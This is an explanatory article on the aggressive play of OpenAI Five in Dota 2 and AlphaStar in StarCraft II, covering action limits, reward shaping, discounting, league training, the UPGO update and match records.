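# Aggressive play and action limits in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

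## The two games, the two agents and the words for risk

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are computer programs that learned to play competitive video games and beat professional players in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game between teams of five. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game that professionals usually play one on one. Both programs became known for early, forceful attacks, and their developers limited how fast they could react or act. Whether those attacks were bold, careless or correct depends on what a player can lose and gain by attacking in each game.

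### How the games are won and lost

In Dota 2 the two teams start in opposite corners of a square map, and each player controls a single character, the hero. Each base contains a building, the ancient, and the game ends when one team destroys the other's. Kills help a team win only indirectly, because the other team is a hero short until the dead one returns and the killers earn gold. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how heroes also collect gold from creeps, small computer-controlled soldiers that stream out of both bases along three lanes. Players call this patient gathering "farming", and heroes spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and a hero who struggles to kill one creep at the start can often kill several with a single stroke by the end.

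A dead hero returns after a wait, which the player can skip by paying gold (a "buyback"). A death therefore loses a team time and earns the killers gold. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explained that gold also comes from destroying buildings, and that killing a rich hero earns more than killing a poor one, so repeatedly killing the weak supporting heroes earns a team less than its score suggests. Attacking also takes time, even when nobody dies. OpenAI (2018), introducing its system that June, pointed out that heroes who group up to attack the towers on the lanes could have spent that time farming. In return, the team gains control of the map.

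StarCraft II starts each player with a small base and a few workers. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, break victory down into four steps: accumulate resources, construct production buildings, amass an army, and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. Players choose among three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg) with different units. Unlike a Dota 2 hero, a dead unit does not return, and replacing it costs resources again. Building soldiers early also uses resources that could have gone into more workers, who would have earned them back. But an attack can be worthwhile without damaging a building if it kills enough of the opponent's workers. AlphaStar's training produced one strategy that sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, just to disrupt the opponent's workers.

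Both games hide the parts of the map where a player has no units nearby, so an attacker often cannot know what is waiting there. Neither game has turns. Dota's engine advances 30 times a second and StarCraft's 22.4 times at its fast setting, so a player who stops to think leaves heroes standing and workers idle. Small delays add up, because whoever gets money first has the stronger force in the next fight. An attack also takes up the opponent's attention. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the professionals who lost to AlphaStar, said afterwards that he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes.

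### Why speed counts for more in StarCraft

Players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues put most humans between 30 and 300, with professionals often spiking above 500. The raw count can mislead because it includes repeated and redundant commands. In AlphaStar's first matches against professionals, the program averaged 277 APM and MaNa 390, while the other professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, averaged 678. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, attributed TLO's figure to rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat the same command. Effective actions per minute, or EPM, leaves out such commands and is better for comparing a person with a program. But EPM is usually an average too, so it can miss short bursts of fast play during fights.

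Reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the first possible response to it. Berner and colleagues put the typical human delay in reacting to something seen at about 250 milliseconds. A program can react quickly but issue few commands, or react slowly but issue many, so an action limit (a developer's cap on how many actions an agent may carry out in a given time) does not by itself slow its reactions.

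StarCraft players distinguish "macro", the management of the economy, from "micro", the fast and precise control of individual units in a fight. APM (actions per minute) matters most in micro. At 300 APM, a player gets 50 actions in a ten-second battle. With a hundred units on the field, that is too few to give each one its own order, so the player commands groups and accepts some waste. A program without an APM cap can command each unit separately. A Dota player controls one hero, and in OpenAI Five's games against the world champions a hero had on average about eight kinds of action available at any moment. Extra clicks add little in Dota, but responding to an enemy's spell in time helps. Berner and colleagues accordingly treat reaction time as the key measure of dexterity in Dota and APM as the key measure in games like StarCraft.

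Scientific American raised the worry that a computer clicking at superhuman speed might win at StarCraft without making better decisions. The worry is fair, but speed alone had never been enough. Earlier StarCraft programs executed tens of thousands of actions per minute, and none had beaten a professional.

### How the agents learned

Both programs came out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, give the standard quantity to maximise, the return from time t onwards:

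$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here each r is the reward at one step, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes distant rewards count less. Such an agent learns to attack more often if attacking has tended to raise this sum, so nobody has to program attacks into it. OpenAI Five's sum included extra rewards for events such as gaining gold, while AlphaStar's depended mainly on the result of the game.

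The opponents came from self-play, in which an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. OpenAI Five began with random settings and no human games to imitate. In its first games the heroes wandered around the map, but after several hours of training they were farming and fighting over the middle. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat styles it no longer used. According to OpenAI (2019), it had played about 45,000 years of Dota by April 2019.

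This recipe worked less well in StarCraft. An agent that plays only itself can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where it learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, and ends up back at rock. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the remedy in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and was penalized throughout later training for departing from that imitation. It then trained in a league, where the main agents tried to beat everyone and other agents, called exploiters, tried to find weaknesses in them. The final version trained this way for 44 days, and the league accumulated almost 900 distinct players.

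OpenAI Five learned to attack without human examples, by playing against versions of itself, which shared its habits. AlphaStar started by imitating human play and then also trained against agents that specialized in exploiting its weaknesses.

### The record

OpenAI Five's results below come from the match list that Berner and colleagues published, AlphaStar's from DeepMind and from the league paper.

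| Date | Agent | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Five strong players, four with professional experience | Won 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team Secret (private) | Lost 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars, at The International | Lost both games |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | OpenAI Five | Team Lithium, SG Esports, Alliance (private) | Won all 10 games |
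| December 2018 | AlphaStar, early version | TLO, then MaNa | Won 5–0 and 5–0 |
| January 2019 | AlphaStar, camera prototype | MaNa | Lost 1 game |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | The public, online | Won 7,215 of 7,257 games |
| 2019 | AlphaStar, final version | Ranked players, online | Grandmaster level |

OpenAI Five lost two games in 2018 at The International, Dota's world championship tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reported that the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. It beat OG eight months later, after about eight times as much training computation. Li and colleagues mistakenly place that victory at The International in 2018.

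Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five, which beat OG, as superhuman. If the word means beating the best human players, the claim is defensible, but only for a reduced game. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and the match lasted two games. Results from the public event give the claim some further support. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, but the program won 99% of the remaining games, though 29 teams beat it.

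AlphaStar's final result, by contrast, was a place in Grandmaster, a league on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Kotaku Australia's *AI Masters StarCraft II, Ranked Higher Than 99.8% Of Human Players* describes the league as reserved for the top 200 players in each of four regions. The 99.8% in that title refers to about 90,000 ranked players on the European server, which leaves about 180 people above the program. HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* put the number who could still beat it at 50 to 100, and The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) judged it not quite good enough for the professional world championship series.

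The ratings support the same conclusion. AlphaStar reached 6,275 points as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. TLO, who had lost 5–0 to the early version while playing a race that was not his own, was rated 6,336. By the formula Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used for their evaluation, he would have about a 54% chance of beating the Protoss agent and about an 81% chance of beating the Zerg agent. AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little opportunity to study it and prepare. The review by Li and colleagues lists AlphaStar among the achievements of "superhuman performance", which is wrong for StarCraft. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the Grandmaster result in October, TLO said the program's control did not feel superhuman, and MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

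### Attacking, hurrying and gambling

"Aggressive" is a loose word for play like this, and it tends to run together things that can come apart.

Aggression, strictly defined, is choosing to attack or contest an opponent when waiting or gathering resources was possible. It need not be risky. Five healthy heroes who attack a base while three of its defenders are dead are being aggressive but are probably quite safe.

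High tempo means attacking so quickly and so often that the other side has no time to recover. OpenAI Five played this way in early August 2018. Under the rules of those matches, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items from the shop. According to OpenAI, the couriers brought a constant supply of healing, which let the heroes keep attacking when wounds would normally force them to leave and recover. The healing made this very fast pace less dangerous than it looked.

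Variance is how widely the possible outcomes of a choice are spread, whatever their average. Early in AlphaStar's training, agents in the league favoured very quick rushes with Photon Cannons, which are armed buildings. A player who spends resources on such a rush may win within minutes. If the opponent spots the rush and fends it off, the attacker is left with fewer workers and may never catch up. DeepMind called such strategies risky, and the agents discarded them as training went on.

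A risk is reckless if taking it lowers the chance of reaching one's own goal, so a high-variance play is not necessarily reckless. Suppose a Dota team that has fallen behind would win 20 games in 100 if it kept farming, but 30 in 100 if it forced a fight at once. Fighting is the right choice, even though it may well lose the game on the spot. The same fight would be reckless for a team far ahead that would win 85 games in 100 by waiting and 70 by fighting. A single fight that goes badly can't show whether the choice was reckless, because that depends on how often each option would have won.

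Restraint means giving up an action that would help a player win, or would not put the player at a disadvantage, to avoid harm or risk that the training reward did not count. Caution for the sake of winning does not qualify. For example, a StarCraft player who pulls an army out of a losing battle is protecting the chance of victory, as a well-trained agent should. A player who had already won the decisive battle would show restraint by leaving the opponent's remaining workers alive, even though killing them would have brought no disadvantage.

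## What the training rewards made a risk worth

OpenAI Five's extra rewards, for things like gold, health and buildings, could lead it away from the choices that would win most often. A comparison with an imaginary agent rewarded only for winning helps show how far.

### When only the result counts

Suppose a game comes down to one number, the agent's lead at the end, and the agent wins if that number is above zero. During the game nobody knows what the final lead will be. Let it follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s. The agent then wins with probability

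$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi(m/s)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Four cases show how it works:

| Expected lead | Narrow spread (s = 1) | Wide spread (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead (m = +1) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Behind (m = −1) | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Doubling the spread of outcomes lowers the leading agent's chance of winning by 15 percentage points and raises the trailing agent's by the same amount. The leader already wins in most of the possible outcomes, so a wider spread mostly turns wins into losses, while for the trailing agent it mostly turns losses into wins. An agent rewarded only for winning should therefore reduce variance when it is ahead and increase it when it is behind. If the game is level, the spread makes no difference.

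Such an agent should accept a lower expected lead if the change in spread raises its chance of winning. Suppose its expected lead is −1 point, with a spread of 1, and a desperate attack would lower that lead to −1.5 but widen the spread to 2. The attack is worth making because it raises the chance of winning from 16% to 23%, even though the agent will lose by more on average. Likewise, an agent with an expected lead of 1 point and the same initial spread should accept a retreat that cuts its lead to 0.6 but halves the spread, because its chance of winning rises from 84% to 88%.

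An agent rewarded for the size of its lead, say one point per unit of gold, would refuse both trades, because it is trained only to maximize its average lead and both trades lower that average.

The model is crude, since a lead in a real game tends to grow and an attack usually changes both m and s. But the same curve describes results between players of different strength quite well. For AlphaStar's online games, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the probability of winning as Φ of the rating gap divided by about 568, and the win rates of both AlphaStar and strong human players followed this formula closely.

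### What OpenAI Five collected points for

A game of Dota involves about 20,000 decisions, and a win at the end tells the agent very little about which of them helped. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which adds points for intermediate events to the reward for winning. Berner and colleagues wrote the list once, at the start of the project, from the team's own knowledge of the game, and made only small changes afterwards. These are the entries that matter most for attacking:

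| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining one experience point | +0.002 | The hero who gained it |
| Going from no health to full health | +2 | The hero concerned |
| Destroying an outermost tower | +2.25 | Every hero on the team |
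| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |

OpenAI subtracted 0.6 points for each kill because the gold and experience from a kill already earn points, and it judged the total too high. A bounty of 100 gold earns enough points to cancel the deduction.

The training system then subtracted the average of the five enemies' points from each hero's points. OpenAI explained in 2018 that without this step, two copies of the agent might find situations in which both sides benefit. The following figures are calculated from the published weights and do not appear in the paper. An enemy that dies loses 1 point, which adds 0.2 points to each of the five attackers, or 1 point across the team. After the 0.6 correction, a kill is therefore worth 0.4 points to the team, not counting gold. If each side loses one hero and the bounties are equal, the points cancel.

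Because of the subtraction, neither team earns any reward when both farm in peace at the same speed. Stopping the enemy from collecting 500 gold is worth 3 points, the same as collecting 500 gold oneself. An attack can therefore increase a team's reward without a kill, provided the enemy loses more farming time than the attackers do.

The same subtraction applies to the reward for winning. Each hero on the winning team gets +5 and each hero on the losing team gets −5, so the difference between winning and losing is 10 points per hero.

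A hero kept the points for gold it had gained even after spending or losing the gold. Reviving a hero by buyback therefore deducted no points at the moment of purchase. Any disadvantage came later, from the items the hero could no longer afford.

Reward shaping provably leaves the best strategy unchanged if the extra points track a score attached to each situation, so that an agent that returns to the same situation gains nothing overall. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on this idea but acknowledged that its guarantees did not apply. One reason is that a hero who earns gold and then loses it keeps the points for earning it. Without those guarantees, OpenAI Five could in principle learn to prefer a choice that scored well over one that won more often.

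The shaped reward did not always reflect how likely the agent was to win. While debugging, a team member accidentally found that replacing 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros made the agent stronger. The altered version won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one but earned roughly the same shaped reward. Training had not produced this improvement, probably because it barely changed the reward.

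### Sharing the points, and shrinking them with time

Most of the points for fighting went to a single hero. A setting called team spirit, written τ, determined how much of them that hero shared with its four teammates:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρ_i is the reward hero i earned itself, and ρ̄ is the team's average reward. At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average.

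This setting determines whether training rewards a sacrifice. If one hero dies and loses 1 point so that a teammate can gain 2, the team average is +0.2. The dead hero's reward is −0.64 when τ is 0.3, so training discourages the sacrifice, but it rises to +0.2 when τ is 1. The break-even point is a τ of about 0.83.

OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 over the long training run for the agent that beat OG. OpenAI started it low because a hero that shares the reward for a teammate's good move learns little about its own moves. In short test runs, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very beginning, but 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best late in training but did not test that.

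Such noise may also have shaped which risks the agent could learn to take. In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, to check its methods. As Rerun's heroes began to use the Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that the enemy can then pick up, their skill fell. Banning the item let them improve again. The proposed explanation is that the Rapier made the points in a game vary so much that the agent could no longer estimate how well it was doing. The original agent had encountered the item only after team spirit had reached 1. If this hypothesis is right, an agent can have trouble learning high-variance play even when that play is worthwhile.

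A second adjustment reduced the points as the game went on. Heroes become so powerful that the last part of a game generates far more gold and kills than the first, and training would otherwise have concentrated on it. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

$$0.6^{\,T/10\text{ min}}$$

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.36 after 20 minutes and 0.10 after 45. A death that costs 1 point at the start costs a tenth of a point in a long game's final minutes, while the win keeps its full 5. Gold shrinks less in practice, because heroes collect more of it later. But the fixed penalty for dying fades, and near the end the result outweighs it more and more.

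### The price of a wound

OpenAI Five also gained and lost points as its heroes' health changed. A hero with a fraction x of its full health held a health score of

$$h(x) = \frac{x + 1 - (1-x)^4}{2}$$

and each change in that score counted double. The formula gives the following prices for losing health a quarter at a time, before the reduction for game time:

| Health falls from | to | Points lost |
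|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0% | 0.93 |

Losing the last quarter of a hero's health lowered the reward about 3.7 times as much as losing the first quarter. The reward therefore penalized variance in a hero's own health. Losing half of it for certain lowered the reward by 0.56 points, while an even chance of losing all or none of it lowered the reward by 1 point on average. This penalty applied whether the team was ahead or behind, whereas the caution of an agent rewarded only for winning would depend on which side was ahead.

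When the damage was to the enemy, the subtraction reversed the preference, and the reward favoured killing one target over spreading damage across several. Taking one enemy from full health to nothing was worth 2 points to the team. Taking a quarter of the health from each of four enemies was worth only 1, though the total damage is the same if the heroes are equally tough.

A wounded hero could still have reason to fight, even though losing the last quarter of its health carried a steep penalty. If two heroes with equal health and equal bounties fight until one dies, each team stands to gain exactly what it stands to lose, so even a slight edge makes the fight worth taking in points. OpenAI never tuned the health formula, so there is no sign that anyone chose it to produce a particular style.

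### How far ahead the reward reached

All of these points competed with a win that might be half an hour away, and the discount factor γ decided how much the win still counted. Berner and colleagues express it as a reward horizon, the span of game time over which future rewards still count much:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

In this formula T is the length of one step, 0.133 seconds. A reward that lies t seconds ahead keeps a share of about e^(−t/H) of its value. The main run began with a horizon of 60 seconds and ended with 840. For a win 20 minutes away, the formula gives these shares:

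| Horizon | Share of the win's value that remains |
|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.1% |
| 360 seconds | 4% |
| 840 seconds | 24% |

OpenAI's 2018 announcement expressed the horizon as a half-life, the time after which a reward counts half as much. The longest half-life it gave, five minutes, corresponds to a horizon of about 440 seconds.

The horizon changes the price of a death enormously. Take a hero who dies ten minutes into a game that will last another 20, with points fully shared. The death penalty costs each teammate 0.12 points. At a horizon of 840 seconds, the death is worth that price if it raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. At 180 seconds, no improvement in the chance of winning could pay for it, because the whole difference between victory and defeat is worth only about 0.01 points. The death would have to earn its price back through gold, towers or kills in the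 next few minutes. Half an hour into a game that is one minute from its end, half a percentage point is enough. (These sums, again derived from the published formulas, leave out lost health and the bounty.)

Discounting also favors finishing early. Suppose OpenAI Five, at its longest horizon, could try to finish the game now or wait five minutes and win with a probability of 95%. Counting only the points for the result, it should try now if its chance of winning is above about 81%. A player who only wanted to win would consider it reckless to take those odds instead of waiting. In a real game, the incentive to hurry would be weaker, because a team that is ahead would keep collecting other points during those five minutes.

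The discount has the opposite effect on a team that is behind, because a later defeat is penalised less. The trailing agent in the first table should prefer the gamble's 31% chance of winning to the safe course's 16%. But if the gamble settles the game now and the safe course delays the result by ten minutes, the safe course has the better discounted reward, at −1.7 points against −1.9. Unlike the simple model, OpenAI Five's reward for winning therefore encouraged a team to finish quickly when ahead and could encourage it to stall when behind.

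Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 3-minute horizon, continued its training at several horizons, and measured how often each new version beat the original. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank towards the end. So the agent could learn from consequences many minutes away. But an agent did not need the full 14-minute horizon to become superhuman. Rerun's horizon never exceeded 6 minutes, and it still won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

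The experiment measured wins, not how often the agents attacked. The best evidence that short-term rewards encouraged fighting comes from an earlier stage of the project, when the agents tended to gather all five heroes in one lane and fight whoever came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a trap that gave more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources of the other lanes. To break the habit, OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and deducted 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong lane, so seven seconds there lost more points than a death. A later comparison found that this rule had helped little, so it may not have been what ended the habit.

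### Training on victory alone

If the partial rewards caused the fighting, an agent trained without them should fight less. OpenAI ran a small version of this test, in which it rewarded only the result of the game. It also lengthened the horizon to one hour, so that a win 20 minutes away kept about 72% of its value.

The agent still learned to play, but much more slowly. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of the time. A program OpenAI wrote by hand scored about 100, and the version that beat OG scored 254. Berner and colleagues watched some of the games and thought the agent was weak in the opening, but found that it had learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

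Coordinated fighting can therefore emerge without rewards for gold, health or kills. It is harder to tell how much of OpenAI Five's early aggression came from those rewards, because the run changed the horizon as well as the reward, it stopped far below professional level, and the remarks on style are based on watching games. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced how OpenAI Five played.

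An earlier test on the one-against-one version of Dota had a similar result. An agent trained only on winning and losing took about ten times as long to learn and reached the level of semi-professionals, while OpenAI's best version with extra points beat top professionals.

### AlphaStar's simpler goal

AlphaStar's reward comes much closer to the imaginary agent's. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, with no discounting. The average reward is therefore the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Maximising it is the same as maximising the chance of winning, with a draw counted as half a win.

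AlphaStar's reward was not discounted over time, so a win after five minutes was worth the same as a win after thirty. The reward also included no penalty for losing soldiers or workers. If AlphaStar attacked early, either early attacks won games or something else in its training encouraged them.

The example of human players is one possible explanation. An agent that starts by acting at random learns little from the result at the end of a game, and StarCraft has far too many possible actions for it to find a good plan by chance. Vinyals and colleagues used human games in three ways to keep AlphaStar exploring sensible strategies.

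Every AlphaStar agent began by imitating recorded games from players in the top 22%. A final round of imitation used only games won by players rated above 6,200, about 16,000 in all. The agents' starting point therefore leaned towards what strong players do when they win.

Second, training rewarded the main agents for following particular human plans. Each plan came from a recorded game and consisted of the first 20 units and buildings in order, plus a list of what the player had made over the whole game. AlphaStar earned pseudo-rewards, extra points separate from the result, for staying close to the plan. One was based on the edit distance between the build orders, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, and the other on the number of entries that differed between the lists. Each pseudo-reward was active 25% of the time. AlphaStar could earn points for preparing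 an early rush or a slow economic opening, depending on the plan drawn, so these rewards preserved the human range of risk instead of pushing all play towards attack or defence.

Third, the penalty for drifting from the imitation grew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities p and q over the possible actions a:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

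The penalty is zero when the two sets match and grows as they differ more. It pulled AlphaStar towards human habits, both cautious and bold. Whether any of that amounts to restraint is a question for later.

Together these methods greatly raised AlphaStar's rating in a simplified test with one map and one race. An agent trained without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent. Starting from imitation brought the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the human plans raised it to 1,540. AlphaStar was thus never trained only to win, although the additions helped it win.

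The version of AlphaStar that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 had more varied goals, because DeepMind gave each agent in that league its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat many rivals and also build more of a certain unit. An odd choice in those matches could therefore reflect a goal that DeepMind had assigned to add variety.

### Practising against the hardest opponents

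A reward for winning also depends on whom the agent has to beat. In the final system, a main agent played 35% of its games against current agents and 50% against past members of the league, chosen by difficulty. The remaining 15% went to past exploiters and to old opponents it had forgotten how to beat, or to more self-play if there were none. For the games chosen by difficulty, the chance of meeting an opponent B was proportional to

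$$\left(1 - P[\text{A beats B}]\right)^p$$

where A is the learning agent and p sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take p = 2 for illustration, and three opponents whom the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It will meet the first in about 1% of these games, the second in 28% and the third in 71%.

Matching an agent more often with opponents that beat it discourages gambles that work only on the unprepared. A rush that beats nine opponents in ten would look excellent if opponents were drawn evenly, but here the agent keeps meeting the tenth until it learns to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues wanted this because a strategy with a high average win rate may still be easy to exploit.

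Selecting hard opponents might also have taught AlphaStar some gambles while removing others. An agent that mostly meets opponents it loses to is usually the weaker player, and under the win-probability model, the weaker player benefits from a wide spread of outcomes. No published experiment separates the two effects.

### Did the learning rule favour lucky gambles?

The last possible source of boldness is the rule AlphaStar used to learn from its games. The rule included a new method, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), which was designed to learn from stretches of play that went better than expected without penalizing a good early decision for a later mistake.

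AlphaStar kept an estimate V of how well each situation would turn out, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. UPGO made an action more likely if the return that followed, written G, was higher than V, and less likely if it was lower. The unusual part was how it calculated the return:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \ge V(s_{t+1}) \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

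Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward at that step, and Q is an estimate of how good the action was. As long as the next action was at least as good as expected, the calculation kept using what actually happened. When the next action was worse than expected, it used the estimate V instead.

Suppose an attack begins in an even position, with V at 0. V rises to 0.2 and then to 0.4, but a blunder drops it to 0.1. UPGO credits the decision to attack with 0.4, because the calculation stops just before the blunder. It still penalizes the blunder itself.

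UPGO can credit a decision for a result that was only luck. Vinyals and colleagues could not calculate Q directly for so many possible actions, so they estimated it from the situation that came next. A hidden attack from an even position, for example, might depend on whether the enemy happens to look in the right place. Half the time the position's value rises to +0.6, and half the time it falls to −0.6, so the attack is worth 0 on average. In the lucky case, UPGO follows the rise and credits the decision to prepare the attack with 0.6. In the unlucky case, it stops before the fall and gives the decision 0. The average credit is 0.3, while a safe move that keeps the game even gets 0.

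This example follows from the published formula if V is accurate and nothing else changes afterwards. It shows that UPGO alone can overrate a gamble. None of the studies of UPGO or related methods shows that this happened in AlphaStar, so it remains a conjecture.

Research on self-imitation learning, which Vinyals and colleagues compare to UPGO, gives the conjecture some indirect support. In *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), Oh, Guo and colleagues trained agents to repeat only those past actions that had led to a higher return than expected. They reason that the best strategy could achieve at least as high a return as the agent has already achieved. They state this for deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same result. A single lucky return proves much less when results can vary, as in StarCraft, where a hidden opponent may do something different each time.

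In *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning*, Tang (2020) found that self-imitation pushes estimates of value upwards. In the idealised version, the estimates never exceed the value of the best possible strategy. But Tang warns that using one recorded game in place of an average adds bias, especially when the environment or the agent's own choices make results vary widely. Relying partly on learned estimates, as UPGO does when it stops early, should reduce this problem. Neither study examined UPGO or StarCraft, and self-imitation, unlike UPGO, ignores bad results altogether.

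Other parts of the training worked against any such bias. UPGO was one of several terms, and the agents also learned from the same games through another update that did not stop at bad moves. An agent that relied on a bad gamble would also have faced opponents that could punish it. When Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed set of ten opponents, adding UPGO raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%. If UPGO did encourage gambling, it still helped more than it hurt in that test, though the test did not measure how much risk the agents took.

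## How OpenAI Five attacked

OpenAI Five looked for fights from its first public games to its last, but over ten months of training it became much better at choosing which ones to take. Berner and colleagues base their description of this change on comments from human players, and they warn that the style is hard to analyse rigorously. There is no published count of how often the agent attacked, so the other evidence comes from match lengths, replays and press reports.

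### From constant fights to chosen ones

Early in training, the agent went for large group fights instead of gathering resources for later (farming). If it gained an early advantage, the game could be over in less than 20 minutes. If the enemy avoided fighting and farmed, the agent fell far behind, had no way to recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Berner and colleagues call this style risky, but it may not have been reckless, because an agent that farms badly may have its best chance in an early fight.

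Later versions gave more gold to their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still relied on big group battles and pressed hard when well ahead, but when behind they avoided fights and gathered resources. A discounted reward encourages this, since it favours early wins and late defeats. But it is also good Dota strategy, because the team with better items wins most fights and the weaker team does well to wait until its own items catch up. The pattern alone can't show how much the discount contributed.

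The published match list allows a rough check on this account. These averages are calculated from it:

| Games | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Wins up to 9 August 2018 | 7 | 22:07 |
| Losses, all in August 2018 | 5 | 44:20 |
| Wins over Team Lithium, October 2018 | 3 | 42:55 |
| Wins from January to April 2019 | 9 | 26:32 |

The games up to August 2018 fit the description well, since OpenAI Five won quickly and lost slowly, but surrenders exaggerate the difference in game length. OpenAI Five never surrendered, so its losses ran to the end, while human teams surrendered in at least nine of its 19 wins, including five of the first seven. The other two of those seven averaged 26 minutes.

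The opponents in the early wins and the losses also differed. Four of the early wins came on 6 June 2018, when an older model played teams of OpenAI staff and audience members. Four of the five losses were to professionals, who are better at surviving an early attack. The fairest comparison is therefore between games against the same team on the same day. On 9 August, OpenAI Five beat Team Secret in 17 minutes, then lost to it in 49 and 39 minutes under the same rules. These results support the description, though there were only three games and Team Secret surrendered in the one it lost.

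Wins after August 2018 were longer, averaging 30:38, mostly because of the three games against Team Lithium. The rules had also changed by then to give each team one courier instead of five. Less healing reached the heroes at the front, which would tend to lengthen games even if the agent had not learned to play more slowly.

Before October, OpenAI Five had lost every listed game that lasted longer than 32 minutes. It then won two games against Lithium that lasted more than 48 minutes. So it had learned to win long games, although the list doesn't show whether it ever had to come from behind.

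Some of the times may be wrong, because 31:33 appears three times, against three different opponents, and 20:51 appears twice. Leaving out the three 31:33 entries lowers the early average to 20:32 and barely changes the later one, so a copying error in those entries would not change the overall pattern.

### The losses of August 2018

The audience caused the first of the five losses by choosing OpenAI Five's heroes. It was the third game against the team of casters and former professionals on 5 August, and OpenAI Five had won the first two. According to GosuGamers' *Bots decimate humans in the OpenAI exhibition match*, the spectators deliberately picked heroes who all need a lot of gold. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% before the game began. The estimate reached 17% at one point, and the agent lost after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

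OpenAI Five lost two games at The International. In the first, paiN Gaming started strongly, and the agent regained ground mid-game but then lost to what OpenAI called high-level strategic pushes. The game lasted 52:29, according to the match list. In the second, against the Chinese stars, team fights went back and forth before the agent lost after 45:44. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* later attributed both defeats to weak farming and ganking (surprise attacks on an isolated hero), and judged the agent remarkable at fighting and at the opening phase in the lanes.

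OpenAI did not believe that the courier change caused the defeats, although the agent had trained with a single courier for less than a week. The two losses to Team Secret under the old courier rule support OpenAI's view.

OpenAI's staff thought the agent was probably weaker than the best humans, which gave them good reason to accept more variance. In the last few days before the tournament, they tried high-variance changes to its training, including abrupt changes to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network. Berner and colleagues later concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a poor way to choose such settings.

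### What each habit risked

The developers called the early habit of gathering all five heroes in a single lane a local minimum, meaning that small departures from it scored worse even though a very different plan would have scored better. Five heroes together outnumber almost any group they meet, but they give up roughly two thirds of the income from the lanes and leave their other towers exposed. The plan works only if the group wins fights or destroys buildings quickly enough to outweigh what the enemy earns elsewhere.

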